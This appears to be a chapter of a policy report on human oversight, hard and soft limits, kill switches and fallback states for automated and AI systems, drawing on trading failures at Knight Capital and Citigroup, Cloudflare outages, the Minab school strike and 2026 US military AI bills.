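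Wilson and colleagues point to a legal incentive that makes this worse. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. An organization that adds a reviewer may therefore avoid the duties those rights create, even if the reviewer changes nothing.

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it otherwise. If that pattern holds, adding a human reviewer becomes more likely to worsen results as the AI improves.

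But the finding concerns average performance, and safety can depend on a few severe errors. Suppose a reviewer wrongly delays 20 safe strikes on fixed buildings by a day but stops one strike on a school. Most people would still want the review, even though it lowered the system's accuracy.

Another reply is that Green's critique applies to nominal oversight and that better-designed oversight can work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight fails easily and can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they call for assigned roles, training, time and suitable tools. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls review without these conditions "fictional human oversight" and recommends that organizations test whether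 reviewers have them.

Ghanem concedes more, arguing that other software can do much of the independent checking. People would still decide what the system should do, answer for its results and stop it as a last resort. None of these roles requires a person to approve each action.

These replies show that organizations can design oversight better, but not that most of them do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, so there is little evidence from real workplaces in either direction. Given this gap, an organization that wants to count human review as a safeguard should first have to show what share of realistic errors its reviewers catch.

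### Five seconds before an autonomous weapon fires

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule for mission needs if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven seconds. Its sources include a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them. The figures may be too low for targeting, because a weapons operator may have to interpret symbols for objects far out of sight, while a driver looks directly at a familiar kind of scene.

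The group presents five seconds as a bare minimum and says operators also need training, a clear display and a command culture in which questioning the machine is expected. The rule is also meant to make human approval the default, so that anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify the exception.

The evidence does not fit the proposal well. ARI relies on the Patriot missile incidents of 2003, and in one of them the operator had less than ten seconds. It concludes that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less. That is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. Patriot is also an air-defence system, so the exclusion for time-critical defence might well have covered both incidents.

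Lack of time was only part of the problem. After the first incident, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. In the second incident, a director ordered the launchers to ready status as a preparation, which automatically triggered an engagement. The director either did not know this would happen or had forgotten. A longer window would have helped only if the display had made clear that the system was about to fire.

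Five seconds is too short for a person to verify data. At four words a second, an operator can read about 20 words. That is enough time to read "building last observed seven years ago, no second source" and decide to refuse, but not to open a new satellite image, search for a school's website or call an analyst. The operator can therefore act only on a data check that someone or something else has already done, and only if the result is on the screen.

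The five-second minimum would hardly limit the pace of targeting either. One person spending five seconds on each target could approve 17,280 in 24 hours, while American forces struck about a thousand on the first day in Iran. The minimum would not have protected the school in Minab, because officers had far longer than five seconds and the targeting process already included human approval. It could still prevent the most extreme rubber-stamping, but for planned strikes a useful minimum would be the time a proper check takes.

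### When approval costs lives

In missile defence, requiring human approval can cause deaths. Suppose 12 missiles are approaching, the defenders have 30 seconds to launch interceptors, and each interceptor works 90% of the time. An automatic system can fire at all 12 and stop 10.8 on average. A single operator who reviews each missile for five seconds can approve only six launches, which stop 5.4 on average. A second operator would solve this problem, but adding operators would not help if the defenders had only three seconds, because each review takes five.

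Jamming creates a similar problem. If an enemy cuts the link to a weapon that must wait for approval, the weapon can't act. ARI calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, but points out that nobody can recall an autonomous weapon when its link is cut.

A person can instead make the decision earlier. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person set an "action envelope", which defines what the machine may do by itself and within what bounds. Actions inside it should be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate. The machine takes these actions at full speed, and people audit a sample afterwards. Other actions wait for approval, and the machine is not allowed to take those that can't wait.

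Random auditing works best for errors that repeat. If auditors examine a random 10% of actions and notice 90% of the errors they see, each error has a 9% chance of discovery. A faulty data feed that causes 100 errors would be discovered with probability 1 − 0.91<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99.9%. A single strike on a wrongly labelled building would have only a 9% chance of discovery, and the discovery would come too late. The proposal therefore requires actions that can be reversed, and few uses of lethal force can be.

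For long tasks, people can also decide in advance where checks must occur. Li and colleagues give a formula for the spacing. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier steps were correct, then L steps are all correct with probability at least p<sup>L</sup>. To keep that probability from falling below a target τ, checks can be at most ln τ ÷ ln p steps apart, rounded down. At p = 95%, a target of 50% requires a check every 13 steps, and a target of 90% requires one every two. Irreversible actions still need their own check, however recent the last one was.

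Evidence that people set good rules in advance is mixed. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. That group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while people asked to approve or block each action blocked about 60%.

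People put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through, so the rules themselves were rarely to blame. The experiment shows that ordinary users hesitate to commit themselves, but it is weaker evidence about an engineer or officer whose job is to write such rules and who has time to test them.

Some evidence suggests that people think harder about larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates do not measure the same thing, since users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. But a plan lets the reviewer judge the agent's purpose, which they may need to know to make sense of a single command.

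The best argument for deciding in advance is that people aren't yet under pressure. Months before the war with Iran, officers could have barred strikes on fixed buildings without a recent observation from an independent source. They would have had time to consult analysts and lawyers, and no commander would have been waiting for targets. But a rule like that protects a school only if the commander who later wants to strike it can't waive the rule alone.

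## Limits and fallbacks when the data cannot be checked in time

A hard block is a rule that a person in a hurry can't waive alone. It works even when nobody has time to check the data, because its designer doesn't need to know which records are false. The designer only has to set a limit on the harm a false record may cause and make the block stop the system before it exceeds that limit.

Suppose a trading program may place orders of at most $50,000 each, at most ten times a second, and its owners need five minutes to notice a fault and stop the program. False data can cause at most 50,000 × 10 × 300 = $150 million of unwanted trades. The bound is s × r × t, where s is the size limit, r is the rate limit and t is the time it takes to notice the fault and stop the program. A cap on the running total is safer because it doesn't depend on how quickly the owners react. With a cap of $10 million,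 a program trading at its maximum size and rate would stop after 20 seconds.

| Tool | What it does | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Caps a single action | No dose above 500 mg |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions in a period | No more than four doses a day for one patient |
| Hard block | Stops an action that breaks a limit | The pump refuses to deliver 770 mg |
| Soft block | Warns the user, who can override it | The screen asks the clinician to confirm the dose |
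| Staged release | Sends new data or software to a small group first | One ward tries a new drug table for a day |
| Kill switch | Lets someone stop the whole system at once | A pharmacist halts every dose the software has ordered |
| Fallback state | Determines what the system does after a failed check | The pump pauses and calls a nurse |

Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, a block is not hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. EU rules let a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only if its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorizes it. The reported warnings at Minab, by contrast, were soft blocks.

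### One order on its way to the exchange

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The EU's counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), or RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Both rules require limits on orders but let each firm set the numbers.

Suppose a fund asks its broker to sell 100,000 shares that trade at about €20, an order worth about €2 million. If both sets of rules applied, the order would be subject to the following controls.

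1. The broker checks its total exposure. Under Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), its controls must reject orders that would take the customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold.
2. A price collar blocks the order if the price is far out of line, such as €2 instead of €20.
3. Limits on value and volume block it if someone has typed 100 million shares instead of 100,000.
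4. An algorithm splits this "parent" order into, say, 200 "child" orders of 500 shares. ESMA expects limits on the parent and on each child, and a running total of the children, so that a program stuck in a loop can't sell more than the parent allows.
5. A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the broker sends. A throttle also switches the trading system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.
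6. The exchange applies price and size limits of its own, which the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires in the UK. ESMA tells firms not to rely on these alone.
7. While the order is trading, the broker's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The broker must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

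If prices move too far, circuit breakers can interrupt trading for everyone. A price band, such as the US Limit Up-Limit Down system, prevents trades in a share outside a range around its recent price. A market-wide halt pauses trading in all shares after a large fall in a broad index. Either can give people time to check whether a price reflects real news or a fault.

Many of these limits need data themselves. Price collars and limits on an order's value, for example, both need a recent price. *Market Access Rule*, from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, recommends having a substitute ready, such as the previous day's closing price. ESMA expects even firms that trade without algorithms to have warnings about old data feeds, where relevant.

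FINRA also found that some brokers set limits that were unreasonable for their business or exempted some order types from price controls. Others lacked adequate procedures for returning temporarily raised limits to their old values. A firm can therefore have every control on the list but set them too loosely to stop much.

Limits work however the machine reached its decision. A cap of €2 million applies to an order whether the signal behind it came from a neural network or a typing error. ESMA notes that some firms now use AI to generate trading signals, and that ordinary algorithms often act on these signals without human intervention. It wants firms to consider the full range of signals when they set their limits.

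### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million on them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update that a technician had not copied to one of eight servers.

That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it traded so that it could stop when a customer's order was complete, but engineers had moved the counter in 2005. New orders activated the function, which kept sending child orders indefinitely. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the server.

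The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have stopped very few of them. Several other controls could have helped:

- A comparison of orders leaving the server with orders entering it would have revealed the excess almost immediately.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.
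- A clear rule on when to disconnect would have cut the losses. Knight stayed connected while its staff looked for the fault, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too.
- Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Nobody had designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Price bands might have limited the damage in some stocks. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A market-wide halt probably would not have helped, because Knight was buying some stocks while selling others.

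Knight also had an earlier warning about data in October 2011, when one of its desks used data left over from a weekend test to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added checking the test data to a checklist, but it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. It later paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

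### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London business had more of these controls on May 2, 2022, but still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

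The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, but its price feed was down and the program used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. Leaving the field blank or refusing the order would have been safer, because a default value that looks like data can hide the fault that caused it.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft ones with one click. A final confirmation showed that about $196 billion of orders remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

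| Control | State on the day | What it stopped or would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on a basket's total value | Missing in London, although New York had one at $4 billion | The whole basket |
| Hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume | Missing for orders that went through this algorithm | The whole basket |
| Hard blocks on single orders, at $2 billion or 200 million shares | Worked | $248 billion |
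| Soft blocks | The trader overrode them | Nothing |
| Rejection of orders with missing data or for closed markets | Worked | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspension of orders during trading | Worked, but the limit on price moves was 15%, up from 5% before the pandemic | $163 billion, and more if the limit had still been 5% |
| Staff monitoring | Staff did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders | Possibly much of the selling |

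The selling algorithm spread its orders over the day, so only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion it received was sold in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. Its slow pace acted as a rate limit, although that was not its purpose. Even so, a European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33,880,000, for a total of about £61.6 million.

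Citigroup has since added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London. That is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a basket inflated to $580 million by an extra zero would still get through. The firm also cut its limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, but a basket of several hundred stocks could stay under both limits. Soft blocks are therefore still needed to catch an error such as an extra zero.

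ESMA's 2026 guidance recommends that users have to actively override a soft block, for example by re-entering the order's details. If Citigroup's software had asked for the basket's value in dollars, the trader would have typed 58 million, and the software could have compared this with the $444 billion correctly shown in other fields on the screen. ESMA also wants several soft blocks in a row to alert monitoring staff, so that the trader no longer decides alone.

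### A data file that Cloudflare's limit could not handle

A limit can cause harm if nobody has decided what the system should do when data exceed it. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, runs a machine-learning model that estimates whether each visitor is a bot, based on traits listed in a file. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so the model could keep up with attackers.

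On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The software normally used about 60 traits and had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. An older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero. Like Citigroup's −1, the zero looked like real data, so websites that blocked bots could turn away real people.

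At first, only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers initially suspected an attack. They stopped the automatic updates and installed an old file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors.

Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as data from users, add more kill switches and review how its software fails. It reports in *Code Orange* (2026) that it now releases changes to high-risk data and settings in stages, with automatic monitoring, and returns to the previous version if something goes wrong. For example, if the first stage covers 1% of machines and lasts two minutes, a bad file that the monitoring catches breaks about 1% of traffic for two minutes.

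Cloudflare also defined three fallbacks: software can "fail stale" (keep using the last good data), "fail open" (let traffic through without the check), or "fail closed" (stop the traffic). Its bot detector now fails stale, and fails open if it has no old file. This suits most websites, because letting in a few more bots does less harm than blocking every visitor. A system that guards bank accounts might need to fail closed.

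Failing stale, which means using older data when new data cannot be checked in time, conflicts with a staleness limit unless the older data have their own limit. A bot file from this morning is probably still useful, but one from last year may miss most new attacks. The software should also alert someone when it falls back, because otherwise updates could stop for weeks without anyone noticing.

Cloudflare had another outage before it finished this work. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task, part of the safety programme, that was supposed to delete internet addresses customers no longer wanted on the network. Its request contained an empty value, which the database treated as a request for every customer's addresses, and the task began deleting them all.

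An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks. Because the task worked through the list gradually, the rest were unaffected. Cloudflare has promised a circuit breaker for changes that are too fast or too broad. At the task's average pace, a cap of 1% of the address blocks would have stopped it in about two minutes.

### When stopping is dangerous

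A trading system usually falls back to sending no new orders, but this does not remove the risk from positions it already holds. If a bank has promised a client shares and bought only half of them when its data feed fails, it could lose money on the other half if the price rises. The European Commission therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage outstanding orders and positions.

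A self-driving car needs enough reliable data to keep driving safely after a data check fails, because it can't stop or hand over to the driver instantly. At 30 metres per second, braking at 6 metres per second per second takes five seconds and 75 metres, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. If the main camera fails, a better fallback is to slow down and pull over using the remaining sensors. The car could also hand over to the driver, but if the driver needs five seconds to take control, the car travels 150 metres in that time without slowing down.

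An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose using readings from a glucose sensor. If the sensor freezes on a high reading, the pump can deliver too much insulin and cause dangerously low blood sugar. But if the pump stops completely, a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours. A safer fallback is to deliver a preset background dose, with no automatic increases, and trigger an alarm so the patient knows to measure their blood sugar another way.

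Designers can decide whether to stop a system much as they decide whether to re-check an old record, by comparing expected harms. Stopping is better when the chance that the data are wrong, multiplied by the harm from acting on wrong data, exceeds the harm from stopping. For most trades, the harm from stopping is a missed profit. For the pump, it is small in the first few minutes but grows by the hour, so a pause that is safe at first can become more dangerous than continuing. A fallback state should therefore also have a time limit and a plan for what happens when it runs out.

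### Slowing the system itself

Regulators or exchanges could also slow trading to allow time for more checks. A speed bump delays incoming orders by a short, fixed time. A batch auction collects orders over an interval, then executes the matching ones together at a single price. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made an influential case for frequent batch auctions as a way to end the race among traders to be fastest, which is partly a race to exploit other people's old data.

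Suppose a dealer offers shares at $10.00 and news raises their value to $10.05. If a rival's order arrives a millisecond before the dealer's cancellation, the rival gains 5 cents a share at the dealer's expense. With an auction every tenth of a second, both messages usually arrive before the next auction, so the cancellation succeeds. The one-millisecond lead matters only when an auction falls between the two messages, about 1% of the time. A speed bump that delays both messages equally would not help the dealer, because the rival's order would still arrive first.

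Batch auctions would help less against a faulty program. If Knight's server had traded each of its 154 stocks once per auction, ten times a second for 45 minutes, it would have made about 4.2 million trades, roughly as many as it actually did. Software can compare two prices in a tenth of a second, but that is far too little time for a person to check anything.

The main objection to slowing markets is that automated trading is useful because it is fast. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, which makes it easier for others to buy and sell. Dealers who can update their prices quickly also take less risk and can offer investors better prices, so a delay could make trading more expensive.

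This objection is strongest where speed has value in itself, as in missile defence. In trading, part of the value comes from being faster than a rival, and delaying every firm can remove that advantage at little cost to other investors. The delay has to apply to all of them, because a firm that slows down alone will lose trades to competitors. Cloudflare was not racing a rival when it updated its own network, and it concluded that near-instant changes were often useful but rarely necessary.

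### Many small errors

Limits are better at catching large errors than small ones. A hard block at 500 milligrams would stop the hospital's pump from delivering the 770-milligram dose. But if a nurse typed 85 kilograms instead of 70, the software would recommend 425 milligrams instead of 350, and the pump would deliver the higher dose.

A tighter limit would catch more errors but also block more correct doses. If 1% of 10,000 correct doses exceed the limit, staff will get 100 false alarms and may start overriding alarms by habit.

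Price bands can also miss a gradual error. Suppose a band allows trades within 5% of the average price over the last five minutes, and a faulty program pushes the price down by 1% a minute. The price stays about 2.5% below the average, so it never leaves the band, yet after an hour it has fallen by 45%. Citigroup's limit on price moves avoids this problem because the move is measured from the price when the order began. Set at 5%, that limit would stop the program in about five minutes.

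Running totals and averages can expose small errors that are all in the same direction. Suppose correct doses average 350 milligrams with a standard deviation of 50, and a faulty drug table adds 5% to each. A single dose of 367.5 milligrams looks normal, but the average of 100 doses normally varies by only about 50 ÷ √100 = 5 milligrams, so an increase of 17.5 stands out, provided the mix of patients hasn't changed. By then 100 patients have received the wrong dose, and a 5% error may be tolerable for some drugs but not for others.

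RTS 6 also requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with records from exchanges and brokers, in real time where the data are available. This can reveal trades that one side failed to record, but not a mistaken trade that every party recorded correctly, such as Citigroup's.

Errors in opposite directions are even harder to catch. If one 70-kilogram patient's chart shows 85 kilograms and another's shows 55, the average weight-based dose is correct and both doses are under the limit.

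## How the requirements are written

The way a rule is written affects how well it protects people from false data. A military that wanted to stop strikes based on outdated records could write the rule in at least four ways.

| Form | Example | Who decides what is enough | In a case nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | Do everything feasible to verify the target | The commander, and perhaps an investigator or court later | The duty applies, but people may disagree about what it required |
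| Numeric threshold | Strike no building unless someone has observed it in the last 30 days | Whoever set the number | The number applies, even if it suits the case badly |
| Performance target | Make no more errors than trained analysts do | Whoever designs the test | A good test result means little unless the test included similar cases |
| Required process | Review the intelligence and sign a record before each strike | Whoever carries out the steps | People can complete every step and still miss the problem |

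### The duty to verify targets

The best-known general duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, negotiated between 1974 and 1977. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that an army must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it and, if there is doubt, get more information before attacking. The duty doesn't require an army to own advanced reconnaissance equipment or to be right every time.

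The duty also covers data age. Quéguiner writes that if time passes between the planning and the attack, the attacker has to update the information to make sure the target hasn't changed. This works like a limit on data age with no fixed number, so the commander has to judge how old is too old for each target. Day-old data may be far too old for a truck but acceptable for a bridge.

Article 57 also requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This only helps if someone can still discover the error and stop the weapon. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the school compound in Minab, and that it is unclear whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. If all three were programmed in advance, it may have been too late to cancel the last one even before the first one landed.

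The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security notes that this part of it is widely recognized as customary law. American doctrine is more specific; according to the same analysis, Joint Publication 3-60, the military's targeting manual, requires current target data and a review of intelligence from all sources. Officers may not simply accept an existing database label. Someone still has to decide how recent the data must be to count as current.

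The Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual in 2023. In Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), its general counsel described a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military. The Pentagon had previously objected to such a presumption in the manual. Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes its concern that defenders might exploit the presumption by failing to separate military sites from civilian ones.

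Under the new presumption, commanders may still attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith on the information available and take feasible precautions to verify the target, according to another Lieber Institute article on the revision. The general counsel said the law does not stop commanders from making timely decisions in intense conflicts. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, Voss (2023) considers the changes significant but says they create confusion about how to implement them.

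Most of the difficulty is in the word "feasible". Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that it means whatever is practicable in the circumstances, given the information, time and technology available. No fixed list of checks applies to every strike. The article also cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's argument that because journalists identified the school from public sources, the military presumably could have too.

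That seems right for one building. A commander might argue that doing the same for a thousand targets by the first morning was not feasible. But commanders set that deadline, and if it can make a check infeasible, they can weaken the duty by planning a faster campaign. Quéguiner's reading avoids this problem, at least for targets that can wait, because it requires the attacker to get more information first when there is doubt. Targets that appear suddenly are harder, and for those Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis based on criteria set in advance.

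A number would remove some of this uncertainty, but it is hard to choose one. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a fixed threshold for certainty does not reflect how targeting works in practice. If the law required 95% certainty, a commander could attack 1,000 buildings knowing that about 50 might be civilian, even if another day of checks would have identified most of them. The same rule would forbid firing at a launcher if the commander were only 90% certain that it was being prepared for an attack on a city. A maximum data age avoids part of this problem because it requires a recent observation and leaves the judgement to the commander.

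Völkerrechtsblog argues that when AI helps choose targets, commanders must verify the reliability of the AI system as well as the target itself. This is a reasonable extension, but testing the system would not have corrected the old label at Minab.

### What a number applies to

Numeric thresholds leave less room for argument. In aviation, the horizontal alert limit for a Category I approach is 40 metres, and a pilot in a hurry can't decide to accept 60 metres instead.

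A numerical requirement protects people only if it applies to the right things at the right time. A hypothetical rule for glucose sensors that control insulin pumps requires at least 90% of readings to be within 15% of a laboratory blood test. A manufacturer tests its sensors, passes comfortably and starts selling them.

A year later, one of its five production lines develops a fault. Sensors from the four good lines are within the tolerance 98% of the time, but those from the faulty line only 60% of the time. If the lines produce equal numbers of sensors, the overall figure is (4 × 98% + 60%) ÷ 5 = 90.4%. The company still meets the threshold, although one patient in five wears a sensor from the faulty line.

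The rule also sets no limit on the size of the remaining errors. If a patient's glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre, a reading of 165 and a reading of 60 each count as one miss. The first may do little harm, but the second could lead the pump to withhold insulin from someone who needs it. Repeated low readings could stop insulin delivery for hours.

Numeric rules can address both gaps. A second threshold can forbid any reading that is off by more than, say, 40%. The rule can apply to each production batch as well as to the original design. Suppose the company takes one reading from each of 20 sensors in a batch and accepts the batch only if at least 18 readings are within tolerance. If errors are independent, a batch from the bad line would pass about 0.4% of the time, while a batch from a good line would fail about 0.7% of the time.

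Batch tests can't find a fault that appears after a sensor has spent a week on someone's arm. Aviation deals with this kind of fault by measuring errors continuously while aircraft are using the signal. A sensor company could ask some patients for regular finger-prick tests and compare the results by batch, but patients would already be relying on the sensor.

It also matters who may change the numerical limit. ICAO sets its alert limits for everyone, while trading firms set their own. Citigroup had loosened its limit on price moves before the accidental sale of 2022, which weakened the protection even though the rule had not changed.

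### No worse than a trained human

A performance target sets the result and leaves the method open. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in 2026, includes an example. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The Secretary of Defense could waive this prohibition in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate did not exceed that of trained people doing similar work.

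An early version of Maven would have failed such a test. Just Security reports that the system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

A better system could pass and still be dangerous. Suppose it errs on 8% of images in clear weather and 40% in snow, while people err on 16% in both. If 5% of the test images show snow, the system's error rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 40% = 9.6%, and it passes. In a winter campaign where half the images show snow, its error rate is 24%, or 1.5 times the human rate.

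The total can also hide which mistakes the machine makes. If people make 100 errors, they might overlook 95 tanks and mistake five buses for tanks. A machine that overlooks 25 tanks and mistakes 25 buses for tanks makes half as many errors, but it endangers five times as many buses. A useful test would count the two kinds of error separately.

When testers compare a machine with a human analyst on data verification, the information each receives matters most. If testers gave both the Minab database entry, both would probably classify the school as military, and the machine would do no worse than the analyst. To catch the error, testers would have to score the answers against a fresh observation of the site. They would also have to decide how much time the analyst gets and whether the analyst may look at new images, because a machine could easily match an analyst who has only ten seconds and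 an old label.

Showing that an error rate is low takes many test cases. If people err 1% of the time, a machine must get 299 cases right in a row before testers can be 95% confident that it errs less often. A machine that matches the human rate may still make more errors if it handles more targets. At 1%, 100 targets a day produce about one error, and 1,000 produce about ten.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a similar but less detailed comparison. Their Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense (RAIDA) Act would exempt some weapons from legal and review requirements if the Secretary of Defense found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. A human would have to supervise the exempted weapons continuously, and Congress could object. The Secretary would judge performance under both bills, but Slotkin's specifies what to compare.

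### A required process

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight, and Article 9 sets a process requirement for developers of high-risk systems. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), developers must assess the risks that could arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

A company that sells dosing software would probably have to consider that a nurse may type pounds into a field for kilograms. This helps because the company has to look for the error before it hurts anyone. But assessing the risk doesn't remove it. One company might connect the software directly to the scale, and another might add a sentence to the manual. Someone has to judge whether the response is good enough, which brings back some of the uncertainty of a general duty.

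The developer also has to decide what is foreseeable. Listing only past accidents would be a narrow answer. Blycha and colleagues point out that in negligence law, foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, and nobody needs to have predicted exactly how it would occur. If the same test were applied to military data, planners who know that buildings change use would have foreseen the relevant risk, even if nobody had thought of a school in Minab.

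Processes are easy to inspect because they leave records, but a completed process can rest on a false premise. American doctrine includes a legal review of targets at each level of command. According to Just Security's analysis of the strike, a lawyer who relied on the old classification would not have found the error. The lawyer could have applied the law correctly to a barracks that no longer existed. A better process would require the lawyer to see when and how someone last observed the building.

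### The defense bills of 2026

In 2026, American lawmakers introduced several bills on military AI that combine these forms. Most concentrate on testing, human control or records. The last column below lists the provision in each bill that comes closest to requiring checks on the data a system uses for a particular decision.

| Bill and sponsors | Main approach | Closest provision to a check on input data |
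|---|---|---|
| RAIDA Act (Coons, Reed) | Certification and testing | Testing throughout a system's life, which could include bad data |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | Operators assess whether outputs comply with the law |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Three prohibitions | The error-rate test, if testers include bad data |
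| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Governance, security and audits | A person reviews uncertain or anomalous outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Human judgement and control | The military keeps records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly, Cotton) | Study of AI's effects on operators | None |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (House) | Verification of each target | A second source that is not exclusively AI-generated |

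Only the House bill directly requires a check on the information behind a particular target, and that requirement has the weaknesses discussed earlier. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's rule on anomalous outputs might catch a strange result, but not a false record that looks normal.

Just Security's comparison of the Senate bills questions whether operators have meaningful control if they approve the final output without examining the underlying data. It also finds that the proposals do not address the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations. It cites a count by the monitoring group Airwars of 17,000 targets in 40 days in Iran, or 425 a day.

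Another Senate bill followed in October. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. This could help the Pentagon learn about problems with the models it buys, but the records at Minab were the Pentagon's own.

The requirements were most likely to become law through the annual defense authorization bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on December 8, based on the version it had reported in June and the one the House passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) says that both chambers released versions that day and that differences between them remained.

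The Senate's summer version had the more detailed safeguards. Its Section 1647, which covered autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, required that commanders be able to supervise the system, stop it and understand the context in which it operates. It also required realistic testing, training in how to question and override AI outputs, and a central collection of incident reports. Section 1653 required a clear chain of human command for every use of force.

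The Arms Control Association adds that systems would have had to keep records of "target selection data and logic". This was the closest the Senate version came to a rule on input data. Investigators could have used such a record to find that a system had relied on a seven-year-old image, if the record included the date of observation. But the requirement would not have made the system reject the image. The association also notes that the Pentagon office responsible for the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

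The Senate version adopted Slotkin's three prohibitions but dropped the waiver. That strengthened the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement. It also left the error-rate test without a purpose, since the test only decided when the Secretary could grant a waiver.

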